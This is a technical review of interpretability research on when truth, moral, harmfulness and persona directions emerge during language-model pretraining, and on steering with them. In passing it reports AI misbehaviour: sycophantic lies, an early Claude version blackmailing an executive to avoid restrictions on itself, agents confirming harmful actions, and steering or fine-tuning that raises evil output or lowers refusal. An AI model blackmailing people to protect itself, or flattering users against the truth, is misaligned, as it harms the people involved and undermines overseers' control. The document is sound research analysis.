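These formulas map subjects to answers and aren't truth directions. They matter for truth probes because Ravfogel and colleagues propose that the truth signal comes from comparing a statement with a stored fact. If large models do something similar, truth should become readable first for facts that are common in the training data. The onset would then depend on which facts the researcher chose for the test set. This would also help explain the gradual rise in Pythia, because one group of facts after another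 would become frequent enough.

Researchers could check this by sorting a probe's test statements by how often each fact had appeared in the training data by a given checkpoint. The order of Pythia's training data is public, so they could get these counts. If frequency drives the process, the probe's results on rare facts at a late checkpoint should resemble its results on common facts at an early one. The existing evidence is only a correlation across a few dozen relations and three models. Merullo and colleagues did not vary the frequency of facts experimentally, and relations that people often write about may also be simpler.

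### One truth direction or several

To say when "truth" becomes readable, we have to assume that a probe trained on one set of statements has found something that applies to others. Liu and colleagues found some support for this. Training on many datasets together made their probes work better on unfamiliar kinds of task, while using 800 examples from each dataset instead of ten made little difference. The general signal was also clearer in stronger models. The difference-of-means probe averaged 70% on unfamiliar tasks in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 74% in the 13-billion-parameter version and 77% in Mistral-7B. A general truth direction might also become clearer during training, but this comparison is only suggestive because it covers finished models from two different families.

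In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked models questions from seven datasets and trained probes to predict whether the model's answer was correct. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred well among three sets of general-knowledge questions but poorly to or from biology and mathematics. Probes trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh still did much worse than probes trained on the seventh.

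The studies disagree partly because their probes predict different things. Some predict whether a model's own answer is right, which depends on how hard the question is and how the model reached the answer. The signs of difficulty may be quite different in arithmetic and in trivia. Liu and colleagues instead gave the model prewritten answers, some correct and some not. The probes in the Pythia and Amber series also predicted whether text given to the model was correct.

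The geometric evidence for separate directions is also weaker than it looks. Azizian and colleagues call the directions nearly orthogonal because the cosine similarity between most pairs was below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. But this model's vectors have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in absolute value, so 0.3 would be a considerable overlap.

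Ordinary cosine similarity also gives equal weight to every part of the space, including parts where the activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses a version that corrects for this:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where a and b are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. Suppose that activations consist of two uncorrelated numbers, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 0.01. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, as if they were nearly opposites. The corrected similarity is 0.83, because the second number varies too little to have much effect on either probe's scores. In Llama-3.3-70B, the corrected measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared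 with 56% for the ordinary one.

The same study explains how both camps could be partly right. Probes transferred well among statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, including the sycophantic lies. A probe can therefore fail to transfer because it found a narrow direction, even though a broader one was available.

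A probe that seems to detect truth can also fail on negated sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B, probes on layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, so they ranked almost every false negated statement above the true ones. A probe would do this if it detected whether a city and a country belong together and ignored the word "not". From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe handled both kinds of statement.

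The small transformer, too, computes a match between subject and attribute. An early checkpoint of a large model might contain such a signal across all its layers and pass an onset threshold on plain statements before it represents truth in any fuller sense. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) set out to test whether transfer to negated statements depends mainly on the language model's capability rather than the type of probe. If it does, a probe is most likely to detect matching instead of truth at early checkpoints. Neither the Pythia series nor the Amber study included negated versions of its statements as a separate test.

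Later training can also change how well a truth direction generalizes. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the score fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Tests on ordinary statements alone would have missed this change. Measuring both accuracy within each dataset and transfer between datasets at each checkpoint would show whether a general truth direction forms during pretraining at the same time as the narrower ones or only later.

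## Probes for moral and harmful content, and what an early onset measures

Moral content seems to become readable earlier than truth. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, fitted linear probes to 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, taken every 1,000 steps from the start of pretraining to step 36,000. A probe for moral words passed its threshold at step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Pythia-6.9B's truth probe was still at chance after that much training. However, the two probes used different thresholds, and the moral probe's early onset may reflect its test sentences more than morality.

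### Four probes and their lexical floors

Reblitz-Richardson used four datasets of minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in only a word or two. The first contrasts morally loaded words with neutral ones, covering the six kinds of moral concern in psychology's moral foundations theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The sentiment dataset contrasts positive and negative adjectives, and the syntax dataset contrasts grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In the compositional moral dataset, the action stays the same and the context determines whether it is right or wrong.

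At each layer, Reblitz-Richardson averaged each sentence's token vectors and fitted a logistic probe to the averages. The onset threshold was a mean held-out accuracy of 0.70 across all 16 layers. The lexical floor comes from a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order.

| Dataset | Example pair | Lexical floor | Onset (step) | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
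| Moral words | She betrayed / greeted the woman | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | excellent / terrible food | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Compositional moral | She lied to her parents to protect / humiliate her younger brother | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Syntax | She handed the finished report / finished the report | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The easier a dataset is to classify from its words alone, the earlier its probe reached 0.70.

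For moral words and sentiment, the threshold is below the floor. At step 1,000 the moral probe scored 0.76, but a classifier with no access to the model scored 0.86. If the threshold were instead 10 points above each dataset's floor, the syntax probe would still pass by step 6,000, but the moral-word probe would need 0.96, a score it only just reached at step 36,000. Moral words would probably move from first place to last, so the order depends on the choice of threshold. This alternative isn't fairer, though, because accuracy can't exceed 1 and a fixed margin is therefore harder to reach on datasets with a high floor.

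A moral-word probe scored only 0.59 on the untrained network, so the model learned something in its first 1,000 steps. It may have learned only which words appear in similar contexts, which would give "betrayed" and "cheated" similar vectors. Reblitz-Richardson accepts this interpretation and describes the onset as the point when moral vocabulary becomes separable from neutral vocabulary.

The order of the last two onsets is also uncertain. Across four random splits of the compositional data, the onset was at step 4,000 in two splits and step 7,000 in the other two. The syntax onset comes from a single run.

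### Transfer to unseen constructions

The compositional pairs also differ in particular words, so a probe could learn that "humiliate" marks a wrong act and ignore the rest of the sentence. To test for this, Reblitz-Richardson divided the 200 pairs into four constructions, trained the probe on three and tested it on the fourth. The constructions vary an act's motive, its target (giving bread to a hungry or a wealthy stranger), its consequence (keeping a secret that leaves a sister safe or hurt) or the roles of the people involved (a judge who accepts a gift to free an innocent or a guilty prisoner). They share almost none of the words that differ within pairs, so learning particular words should help very little on the fourth construction.

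In the finished model, the probe averaged 0.85 on the unseen construction, close to its 0.86 on familiar ones. A bag-of-words classifier scored 0.60. The ability emerged between steps 2,000 and 9,000. Transfer accuracy rose from 0.55 in the untrained network to 0.67 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000, then levelled off at about 0.82 by step 9,000. The signal was clearest in the middle layers.

With a threshold of 0.70, this harder test has an onset of step 3,000, earlier than the 5,000 in the table. This is probably because the table's figure averages over all 16 layers, including some where the signal is weak.

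Even this test doesn't fully exclude a word-level explanation. A bag-of-words classifier treats all words as unrelated, whereas a language model gives similar words similar vectors. A probe that has learned to associate "humiliate" with wrongdoing could therefore transfer to "hurt" and "guilty" without using the context. A classifier based on fixed word vectors would have been a stricter baseline, but the study doesn't include one. The pairs that vary the target are harder to explain this way, because "hungry" is a less pleasant word than "wealthy" but belongs to the moral sentence. Accuracy was at least 0.80 on every construction, including these pairs.

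The labels are also debatable. The dataset labels it immoral to give bread to a wealthy stranger, and moral for a judge to accept a gift if the prisoner is innocent. The results are good evidence that the model represents something more general than individual words, but weaker evidence that it represents whether an act is right.

### Saturation and fragility

Accuracy on moral words levelled off very early in pretraining. It reached 0.94 by step 4,000 and hardly changed over the rest of the series, which covers only about 76 billion tokens, less than 2% of the model's pretraining. Accuracy in the Amber study levelled off early too. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Output Dilution*, found a similar pattern in OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Accuracy was 92.1% at the first published checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, and 93.7% after 5 trillion.

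A flat curve near the ceiling could hide further development, so Reblitz-Richardson added a second measure, fragility. It records how much random noise the activations can take before the probe fails. For each layer, the critical noise is

σ* = the smallest σ in S for which the probe's accuracy on h + ε is below 0.6

where ε is drawn from N(0, σ²I), meaning that each number in the vector h gets its own normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. S is a list of noise levels: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. If the probe survives all of them, the study records the highest. A low σ* means that the representation is fragile.

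Critical noise depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose a probe reads a single number, which is +1 for every moral sentence and −1 for every neutral one. With noise of size σ, the probe is right with probability Φ(1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 63% at σ = 3 and 54% at σ = 10, so the critical noise is 10. Dividing every activation by eight changes the values to +0.125 and −0.125. Accuracy is then 66% at σ = 0.3 and 55% at σ = 1, so the critical noise is 1. In both cases, the probe is always right without noise, and the two groups are equally distinct relative to the size of the activations.

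This problem of scale affected the real measurements. In raw units, average critical noise for moral words fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, as if the representation kept getting more fragile long after accuracy had levelled off. At the end, late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones, but their activations in OLMo 2 1B are also about eight times as large.

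Reblitz-Richardson therefore rescaled the activations of every layer at every checkpoint to the same average size. Critical noise was then nearly flat, at 13.8 for step 4,000 and 15.0 for step 36,000. The ratio between late and early layers fell to about two, and even that may not reflect a real difference in robustness. Activation scale had caused most of the later change in critical noise and most of the difference between layers. With scale corrected, fragility changes little more than accuracy does after step 4,000.

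Reblitz-Richardson briefly fine-tuned copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. Moral-word accuracy ended at 0.74 or 0.75 in all three, so moral text made moral words no more readable than Darwin's text did. The copy trained on repeated statements was the most fragile, and this result did survive the rescaling correction. However, the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the fairy-tale copy barely excludes zero, running from 0.01 to 0.91.

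### Harmful requests in an untrained network

Harmfulness directions have an even earlier onset. Researchers traced them through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from random weights to the finished Instruct model. The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and covered seven subcategories, including violence, hate speech, privacy violations and financial crime. Each subcategory had 1,000 training prompts and about 150 test prompts. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. At each checkpoint, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction for every subcategory at layer 15, the layer that worked best in the Instruct model.

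These directions had an AUROC of around 0.9 before any pretraining. A network with random weights can't represent harm, so the directions must have picked up some other difference between the datasets. The researchers tried several test sets to find out what it was.

| Test set | AUROC at early checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from BeaverTails and Alpaca | About 0.9, even at step 0 |
| The same prompts, reworded to avoid the training vocabulary | 0.6 to 0.8 for some subcategories, but still near the maximum for violence and privacy |
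| Harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets | Irregular, and surprisingly high at some checkpoints |
| Harmful prompts and harmless versions with the same sentence structure | Near chance at step 0, then a fairly steady rise |
| Harmful prompts and harmless versions with a different sentence structure | High again at some checkpoints |

Only the test with matching sentence structure produced a curve that looks like learning. The other tests still contained clues in their vocabulary, phrasing or prompt format.

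The last two test sets came from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which had found the same weakness in finished chat models. Its probes classified prompts from familiar datasets with more than 98% accuracy, but a simple classifier based on word counts was often nearly as good. The researchers then made harmful prompts harmless without changing their form, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a request for instructions. The probes still labelled between 63% and 92% of these prompts as malicious. After the researchers rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified at least 83% of them correctly. The probes were evidently detecting the phrasing of harmful requests more than their purpose. The models may still have represented harm, since the probes could fit their training data without using such a representation.

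The usual check with shuffled labels would not have caught this, because shuffling removes the link between the labels and any clue, superficial or not. Twenty shuffled runs on Olmo 3 had an average AUROC of 0.51, but individual runs varied widely at later checkpoints, some scoring very high and others very low, so a single shuffled run is a poor control. If a shuffle happens to put slightly more harmful prompts in one group, the difference of means tilts toward the real difference between the datasets. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even a slight tilt can separate the datasets almost perfectly when they are already far apart.

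### When all the directions change together

The seven subcategories had nearly identical AUROC curves on the ordinary test set. Their directions also turned at the same checkpoints, most sharply between the base model and SFT. The average vector for harmless prompts also moved most at these checkpoints, so much of the change wasn't specific to violence or hate speech, or even to harm.

A change in the model's internal coordinates would have this effect. Suppose that between two checkpoints every activation h becomes Rh, where R is a rotation. Every direction d then becomes Rd, and for any two directions

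(Rd₁) · (Rd₂) = d₁ · d₂

The Olmo 3 results roughly fit a pattern in which each direction may change but the angles between directions stay the same. The directions kept turning throughout training, while the angles between the subcategory directions changed little after the first 100,000 steps. The fit isn't exact, since SFT also moved the directions for privacy violations and hate speech closer to the one for general harm.

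The shared pool of harmless prompts adds a further resemblance. Each direction is m − s, where m is the average vector for one kind of harmful prompt and s is the average for the harmless ones. Suppose that m₁, m₂ and s are at right angles and equally long. Then

cos(m₁ − s, m₂ − s) = ‖s‖² / (2‖s‖²) = 0.5

so the two directions look related although m₁ and m₂ have nothing in common. A change in s will also move both directions at once.

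In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured this effect in OLMo 2 1B with six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic. Their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 when all six concepts shared one set of neutral sentences, but only 0.013 when each had its own matched set. Directions for the six moral concerns, also with matched neutral sentences, averaged 0.26. The moral directions therefore do seem to share something, which formed within the first few thousand steps, but it could be emotional charge instead of morality because the study has no control for emotional but non-moral text.

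A jump at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the model learned something about a particular concept. Researchers also need to measure unrelated concepts at the same checkpoints, with the same method and matched examples, and see whether the concept of interest changed differently. A claim that SFT reshapes flattery or privacy would need the same comparison.

Probe results did not all change in the same way during pretraining. A truth direction in the same Olmo 3 checkpoints started lower and rose, and the four OLMo 2 probes had different onsets, but differences between the datasets could explain both results. The construction-transfer curve is better evidence of when a particular kind of content became readable, although it also lacks a comparison with a non-moral concept tested in the same way.

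### Steering the finished model

The Olmo 3 researchers also used directions from six checkpoints to steer the Instruct model. They asked it a balanced mix of harmful and harmless questions while adding each direction at strengths from −2 to 2, where positive values push toward harmfulness. A language model then classified each reply as a refusal, an answer or incoherent text. Without steering, the Instruct model refused about 31% of the questions.

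Steering with directions from the earliest checkpoints tended to make the output incoherent, and scaling them to the size of the model's activations did not give reliable control over refusals. From about step 100,000, or some 420 billion tokens, pretraining directions had modest and predictable effects. Directions from post-training checkpoints were much stronger. Even a small positive strength could raise refusals sharply, and at higher strengths the model refused nearly everything. Negative strengths lowered the refusal rate only slightly.

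The study tested all the directions in the finished model, whose internal coordinates had changed since the early checkpoints, so the results don't establish that harmfulness first affects behaviour at step 100,000. An early direction might have worked in the checkpoint it came from, and the same possibility applies to steering with early persona vectors. Steering each checkpoint with its own direction would test this, but early base models have not been trained to refuse, so researchers would need to measure another behaviour. The study also reports no comparison with random vectors of the same length.

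Refusal is an imperfect measure of harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for the two in three chat models. They added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering toward harmfulness made the models more likely to answer that it could, while steering toward refusal tended to produce "No", which is how a refusal begins but is also the correct answer. If refusal depends on more than perceived harm, that may explain why subtracting harmfulness did little to reduce refusal in Olmo 3.

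### Recognizing harm and avoiding it

As with flattery, a model can represent moral content well without tending to act morally. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that five kinds of moral concern were linearly separable in the representations of all seven base models it tested.

The way a model responds to harmful requests can change greatly after that point. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested versions of Olmo 3 7B on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. That fell to 3.0% after SFT and stood at 3.9% in the finished Instruct model. But one version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning gave unsafe answers to 55.7%. All these versions started from the same pretrained weights, so the moral content already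 readable there did not settle how they would behave. (The base model's 39.0% isn't a clean measure of willingness to help with harm, since base models often fail to answer requests properly.)

When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models' internal harmfulness signal hardly changed. A harmfulness probe could therefore give similar readings for a model that refuses and one that complies. To find when a moral disposition emerges, researchers would have to record each checkpoint's default behaviour.

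Some studies of finished models compare a model's judgments with its actions. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) asks a model as an observer which option in a scenario is right, then puts it in the same scenario as the agent and logs what it does. According to the study, whether the model's actions match its judgments depends on post-training. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, in tasks where a fact about a person made a routine action harmful. Without step-by-step reasoning, agents asked for a judgment said to stop in 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks, but also in 38% to 44% of nearly identical harmless ones. With reasoning, they often described the conflict in their own words but still confirmed the harmful action.

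## Persona directions extracted from early checkpoints

Researchers can look for truth and harmfulness using sentences written in advance, since both are properties of a text. But a character trait is a way of behaving, so the usual method for finding its direction has the model write in character first. Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this method throughout the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. They obtained working directions for three of their four traits after 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2% of pretraining. The directions came from text about a fictional man called Alex, so it isn't clear how they relate to the model's own character.

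### How to build a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues developed the method for finished assistants. Anthropic's summary of their work, *Persona vectors* (2025), describes experiments on Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly with three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts.

The procedure starts from a trait's name and a short description. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a language model turns these into a scoring rubric and five pairs of opposed instructions, such as one to be cruel and one to be kind. The assistant answers the same questions under both instructions. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows the same method with 20 questions. A second language model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Researchers discard incoherent answers and those that don't follow the instruction, usually with a cut-off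 of 50.

For each remaining answer, they average the residual-stream vectors over all its tokens at one layer. The persona vector is the difference of means

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

where h̄⁺ is the average over answers that show the trait and h̄⁻ the average over answers that show its opposite. To steer, they add a multiple of this vector while the model generates text:

h ← h + α · v

A base model has no training in following instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced each instruction with a description of a character named Alex. One of the evil versions begins "Alex operates with a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm." Its counterpart presents him as a natural helper with a strong ethical compass. Each prompt then gives the start of a situation, such as Alex finding his neighbor's lost wallet, and the model continues the text for up to 64 tokens. Five phrasings of the description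 and 20 situations give 100 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini scored the continuations for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers again kept only those that passed the cut-off of 50 on both.

They also replaced this steering rule with the scaled one given earlier, so the length of v no longer matters. For evil, sycophancy and impoliteness, they set the strength c to 0.5, so the added vector was half as long as a typical activation, which is a large change. For humour, they set c to 0.3 and steered at layer 20 instead of layer 16.

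To measure the steering effect, they gave the model 20 new situations with no description of Alex's character and sampled ten continuations of each, with and without the vector.

### When each trait first yields a vector

The 17 checkpoints run from 4.2 billion tokens to the final base model at 6.08 trillion, and ten come before 130 billion. The table gives the steering effect, in points out of 100, when each checkpoint is steered with its own vector. "ns" marks effects not statistically significant at the 5% level.

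| Checkpoint | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2B and 8.4B tokens | No vector | No vector | No vector | No vector |
| 12.6B | +9.7 | +12.1 | +16.9 | No vector |
| 29.4B | +20.4 | +17.5 | +11.8 | +2.0 |
| 83.9B | +18.6 | +7.6 (ns) | +25.6 | +5.3 |
| 415B | +15.6 | +42.5 | +27.1 | +4.7 |
| 2.97T | +17.6 | +13.6 | +25.4 | +8.2 |
| 6.08T (final base model) | +16.5 | +16.2 | +38.1 | +5.3 |
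| After SFT | +32.3 | +41.5 | +2.5 (ns) | +23.3 |
| After DPO | +17.2 | +26.1 | +17.8 | +11.0 |
| After RLVR (final Instruct model) | +19.4 | +20.1 | +20.6 | +8.6 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues say evil saturates by about 12 billion tokens, which they attribute to how common and simple it is in online text. In their own figures, the plateau comes slightly later. The effect was +9.7 at 12.6 billion tokens and a non-significant +8.7 at 21 billion, then rose to about +20 at 29 billion and did not exceed that level for the rest of pretraining.

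The personas have different ceilings, but their onsets mostly can't be told apart, even though the paper also concludes that each persona has its own onset. Evil, sycophancy and impoliteness all first yielded a vector at the same checkpoint. Olmo 3's released checkpoints are about 4 billion tokens apart, so any difference in order within that interval can't be detected.

Humour was the exception, first yielding a vector at 21 billion tokens and never producing an effect above +9 during pretraining. The lower steering strength may explain some of this, but the SFT model reached +23 with the same layer and strength. The researchers suggest that humour requires a grasp of context that the base model was still acquiring.

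Single figures in the table are not very reliable, since each rests on 20 situations. Between 210 billion and 1.25 trillion tokens, the effect for sycophancy rose from +7 to +42, then fell to +22. The judge adds some uncertainty too. Two people agreed with it 91% of the time, but the test was easy, because they were comparing texts it had scored below 20 with texts it had scored above 70. Repeating the extraction with another judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave nearly the same vectors for all four traits, with cosine similarities of at least 0.93.

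The study compared each real vector with two controls, a random direction and a shuffled vector. To make the shuffled vector, the researchers took the same filtered continuations, flipped each label with probability one half and recomputed the difference of means. They applied both controls at the same layer and strength as the real vector, with three random seeds at each of five checkpoints. The real vectors had effects three to ten times as large as the controls. Both controls tended to lower the sycophancy score, so the rise under the real vector can't be a by-product of disturbing the model.

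The controls don't establish that each vector is specific to its trait. A direction for hostile or gloomy writing in general would outperform a random one and might raise the scores for both evil and impoliteness. The researchers could test for this by steering with the impolite vector and scoring the output for evil. This matters because the two vectors changed in parallel over pretraining, and the researchers suspect that the representations are intertwined.

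### Why the true onset may be earlier

The procedure can't produce a vector until the model writes coherent text that expresses the trait. At 4.2 billion tokens, all four traits failed for lack of coherence. At 8.4 billion, the continuations for sycophancy and impoliteness were still incoherent, while those for evil and humour were coherent enough but did not show the trait. A model at this stage might already process descriptions of cruelty and kindness differently without being able to write either. The figure of 12.6 billion tokens is therefore the latest point by which these directions had formed. (The paper calls it a lower bound on emergence, but it is an upper bound on the date.)

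After that point, fluency and steering strength seem largely separate. The share of continuations that passed the filter generally rose during pretraining, but vectors from checkpoints with a low pass rate could steer as strongly as those from later checkpoints.

Researchers could extract persona directions from checkpoints that cannot yet write fluently by giving them text written by another model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Assistant Axis* with the base version of Gemma 2 27B. They had the instruct version play hundreds of roles, from consultant to ghost, and fed its answers to both versions. The main directions along which the roles differed were nearly identical in both.

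At a very early checkpoint, however, a direction extracted from prewritten text may again reflect only word choice, since cruel and kind passages use different words. Steering could show whether the direction captures more than vocabulary, but a judge can score steered text only if it is fluent enough to read.

Extraction can also fail in fully trained models, because of refusal rather than incoherence. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to build an evil vector for the assistant gpt-oss-20b. The model refused to write evil answers, so they had nothing to average. A vector from a fine-tuned variant still worked when they transferred it to the original model. Failure to extract a vector for either reason is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the representation.

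### Steering later models with early vectors

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also used vectors from each base checkpoint to steer the three post-trained versions of Olmo 3 7B, this time in the chat format. If an early vector still steers these models, later training can't have entirely replaced the direction.

| Trait | Source of the vector | Effect on SFT model | Effect on DPO model | Effect on final Instruct model |
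|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 12.6B tokens | +1.1 (ns) | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Evil | 29.4B | +11.9 | +2.9 | +1.4 |
| Evil | 2.97T | +32.4 | +9.4 | +4.8 |
| Evil | Final base model | +24.0 | +12.6 | +11.3 |
| Sycophantic | 12.6B | +3.2 (ns) | +4.3 | +4.7 |
| Sycophantic | Final base model | +9.8 | +7.7 | +7.1 |
| Impolite | 12.6B | +2.6 (ns) | +0.1 (ns) | +0.8 (ns) |
| Impolite | Final base model | +20.0 | +10.3 | +9.6 |
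| Humorous | Final base model | +6.4 | +3.2 | +1.2 |

The researchers' conclusion that very early vectors still steer the finished assistant is generous for the earliest ones. The first evil vector raised the final Instruct model's score by 0.09 points out of 100, which is too little to notice in the text. The effect is statistically significant, presumably because the unsteered model scores almost zero on every prompt, so even a tiny rise is consistent. Impolite vectors had no significant effect on the Instruct model until 2.97 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining. The strongest evidence for early transfer is sycophancy, which rose by nearly 5 points with the first available vector.

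The SFT column is better evidence that the direction persisted through pretraining. An evil vector extracted after 29.4 billion tokens, 0.5% of the way through pretraining, raised the SFT model's score by 12 points. The same vector had much less effect after DPO, which seems to have made the model less responsive to it. Its weak effect on the final model therefore doesn't mean that pretraining had overwritten the direction.

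The paper claims that post-training suppresses personas mainly at the DPO stage. For evil, impoliteness and humour, the effect of steering with the final base model's vector fell by about half between SFT and DPO. RLVR changed it much less, except for humour. Sycophancy fits the pattern less well, since its effect fell by only two points at DPO and the effect of vectors from the earliest checkpoint rose slightly. When the researchers instead steered each post-trained model with its own vector, the effect on sycophancy fell from +42 to +26 at DPO.

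With each model's own vector, the impoliteness effect followed a different pattern, dropping to +2.5 after SFT and recovering to +18 after DPO. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that SFT suppresses rudeness because its example replies are polite. But the vector from the final base model made the same SFT model 20 points ruder, so the model could still produce rude text. SFT may have made a good impoliteness vector harder to extract. The two tests also used different layers and steering strengths, which could explain part of the gap.

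"Suppression" here refers to how a model responds to a push and does not imply that the model was evil by default before DPO.

### How much the directions change

The persona vectors from the earliest usable checkpoint had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their versions from the end of pretraining. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the similarity of two random directions in OLMo 2 7B's 4,096-dimensional space has a standard deviation of about 0.016 (1/√4096). The relationship is still loose, since the vectors are about 73 degrees apart and only 9% of the early vector's squared length lies along the final one (0.3² = 0.09).

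Random directions are also a weak baseline, because vectors for different traits in the same model can be much more alike than random directions are. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.75 between the vectors for "calm" and "dependable" and 0.64 between those for "outgoing" and "careless". An early evil vector can be called an early version of evil in particular only if it is more similar to the final evil vector than to the final vectors for other traits. The study's two-dimensional map of all its vectors suggests that it is, since the four traits were already separate at the start and each followed its own path.

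However, the similarity of 0.3 may understate the continuity. Few continuations passed the filter at early checkpoints, and averaging over so few texts adds noise, which pulls the similarity toward zero. The model's internal coordinates may also have rotated, as the harmfulness directions in Olmo 3 suggest. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a description of Pythia-70m's activations fitted at step 3,000 failed completely at step 143,000, but accounted for 73% of the variance there after a rotation. Olmo 3's persona vectors turned most early in pretraining, and vectors from neighbouring checkpoints were similar throughout.

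The wording of the prompts affects the extracted direction about as much as hundreds of billions of tokens of training do. For evil, the researchers built two more vectors from the final base model, one from short dialogues in which Alex speaks and one from stories. The three vectors had pairwise similarities below 0.5, although each steered the model toward evil in more than one format. A single model therefore has several usable directions for "evil", and a comparison across checkpoints tracks only the one extracted with a particular set of prompts.

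To see whether the meaning of the traits changed too, Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model classify the texts from which the vectors were extracted. They sorted evil by psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots: harm as a means to an end, revenge for wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and sadism. Harm as a means to an end dominated, while wounded pride and idealism were rare throughout. Sadism became more common early in pretraining. For sycophancy, the share of continuations that avoided addressing a problem directly fell steadily.

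Sadism may grow simply because the model gets better at continuing the descriptions. In at least one of them, Alex takes satisfaction in the pain he causes, so a model that continues it better will write more sadistic text, whether or not its concept of evil has changed.

### The replication on Apertus

The researchers repeated the study on 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B. This replication can't confirm the early date, because the first released checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. The evil and impolite vectors already worked at that point. The result for sycophancy was less clear, with the first significant effect at 630 billion tokens.

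Apertus was easier to steer than Olmo 3, especially toward humour. At 420 billion tokens, impolite vectors raised the score by 39 points with c at only 0.15. By the end of pretraining the gain was only 22 points, so persona vectors don't always grow stronger with training. The evil curve is hard to interpret over time because the researchers used c = 0.2 up to 4.2 trillion tokens and c = 0.5 afterwards. They used the lower value early on because 0.5 made those checkpoints incoherent.

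Vectors from the final Apertus base model raised sycophancy and impoliteness in the Instruct model by nearly 30 points, far more than in Olmo 3. Evil vectors again transferred poorly. They raised the evil score by at most 9 points, and by less than 5 for most checkpoints, even though the researchers steered more strongly with the early ones. In both models, post-training left the assistant fairly resistant to evil vectors from pretraining. The study steered only one post-trained version of Apertus, so the finding about DPO comes from Olmo 3 alone.

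The vectors drifted less in Apertus, probably because its checkpoint series starts later. Sadism grew again, but the decline in indirect sycophancy did not recur, so that decline may be specific to Olmo 3's training data.

### Alex's character and the model's own

A persona vector from a base checkpoint captures how activations differ between text about a cruel Alex and text about a kind one. It doesn't show which Alex the model would write about without a description. The unsteered scores are a closer measure of that, and for evil they were low, averaging 1.5 out of 100 in the final base model. But they still reflect only how the model predicts a stranger called Alex will behave.

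There is good evidence that models use some of the same directions for fictional characters and for the assistant. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions from third-person stories and tested them in Anthropic's assistant Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one scenario, an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to prevent restrictions on itself. Steering toward "desperate" made blackmail more common and steering toward "calm" made it rarer, which shows that a direction taken from fiction can change what an assistant does.

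In the same study, the vectors for the current speaker's emotions were much the same whether the speaker was the user, the assistant or an unnamed "Person 1", so such a direction reveals little about the assistant in particular. The vectors tracked the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting signal for the assistant's own state. If persona vectors work in a similar way, the model can use an early evil vector to write any evil character.

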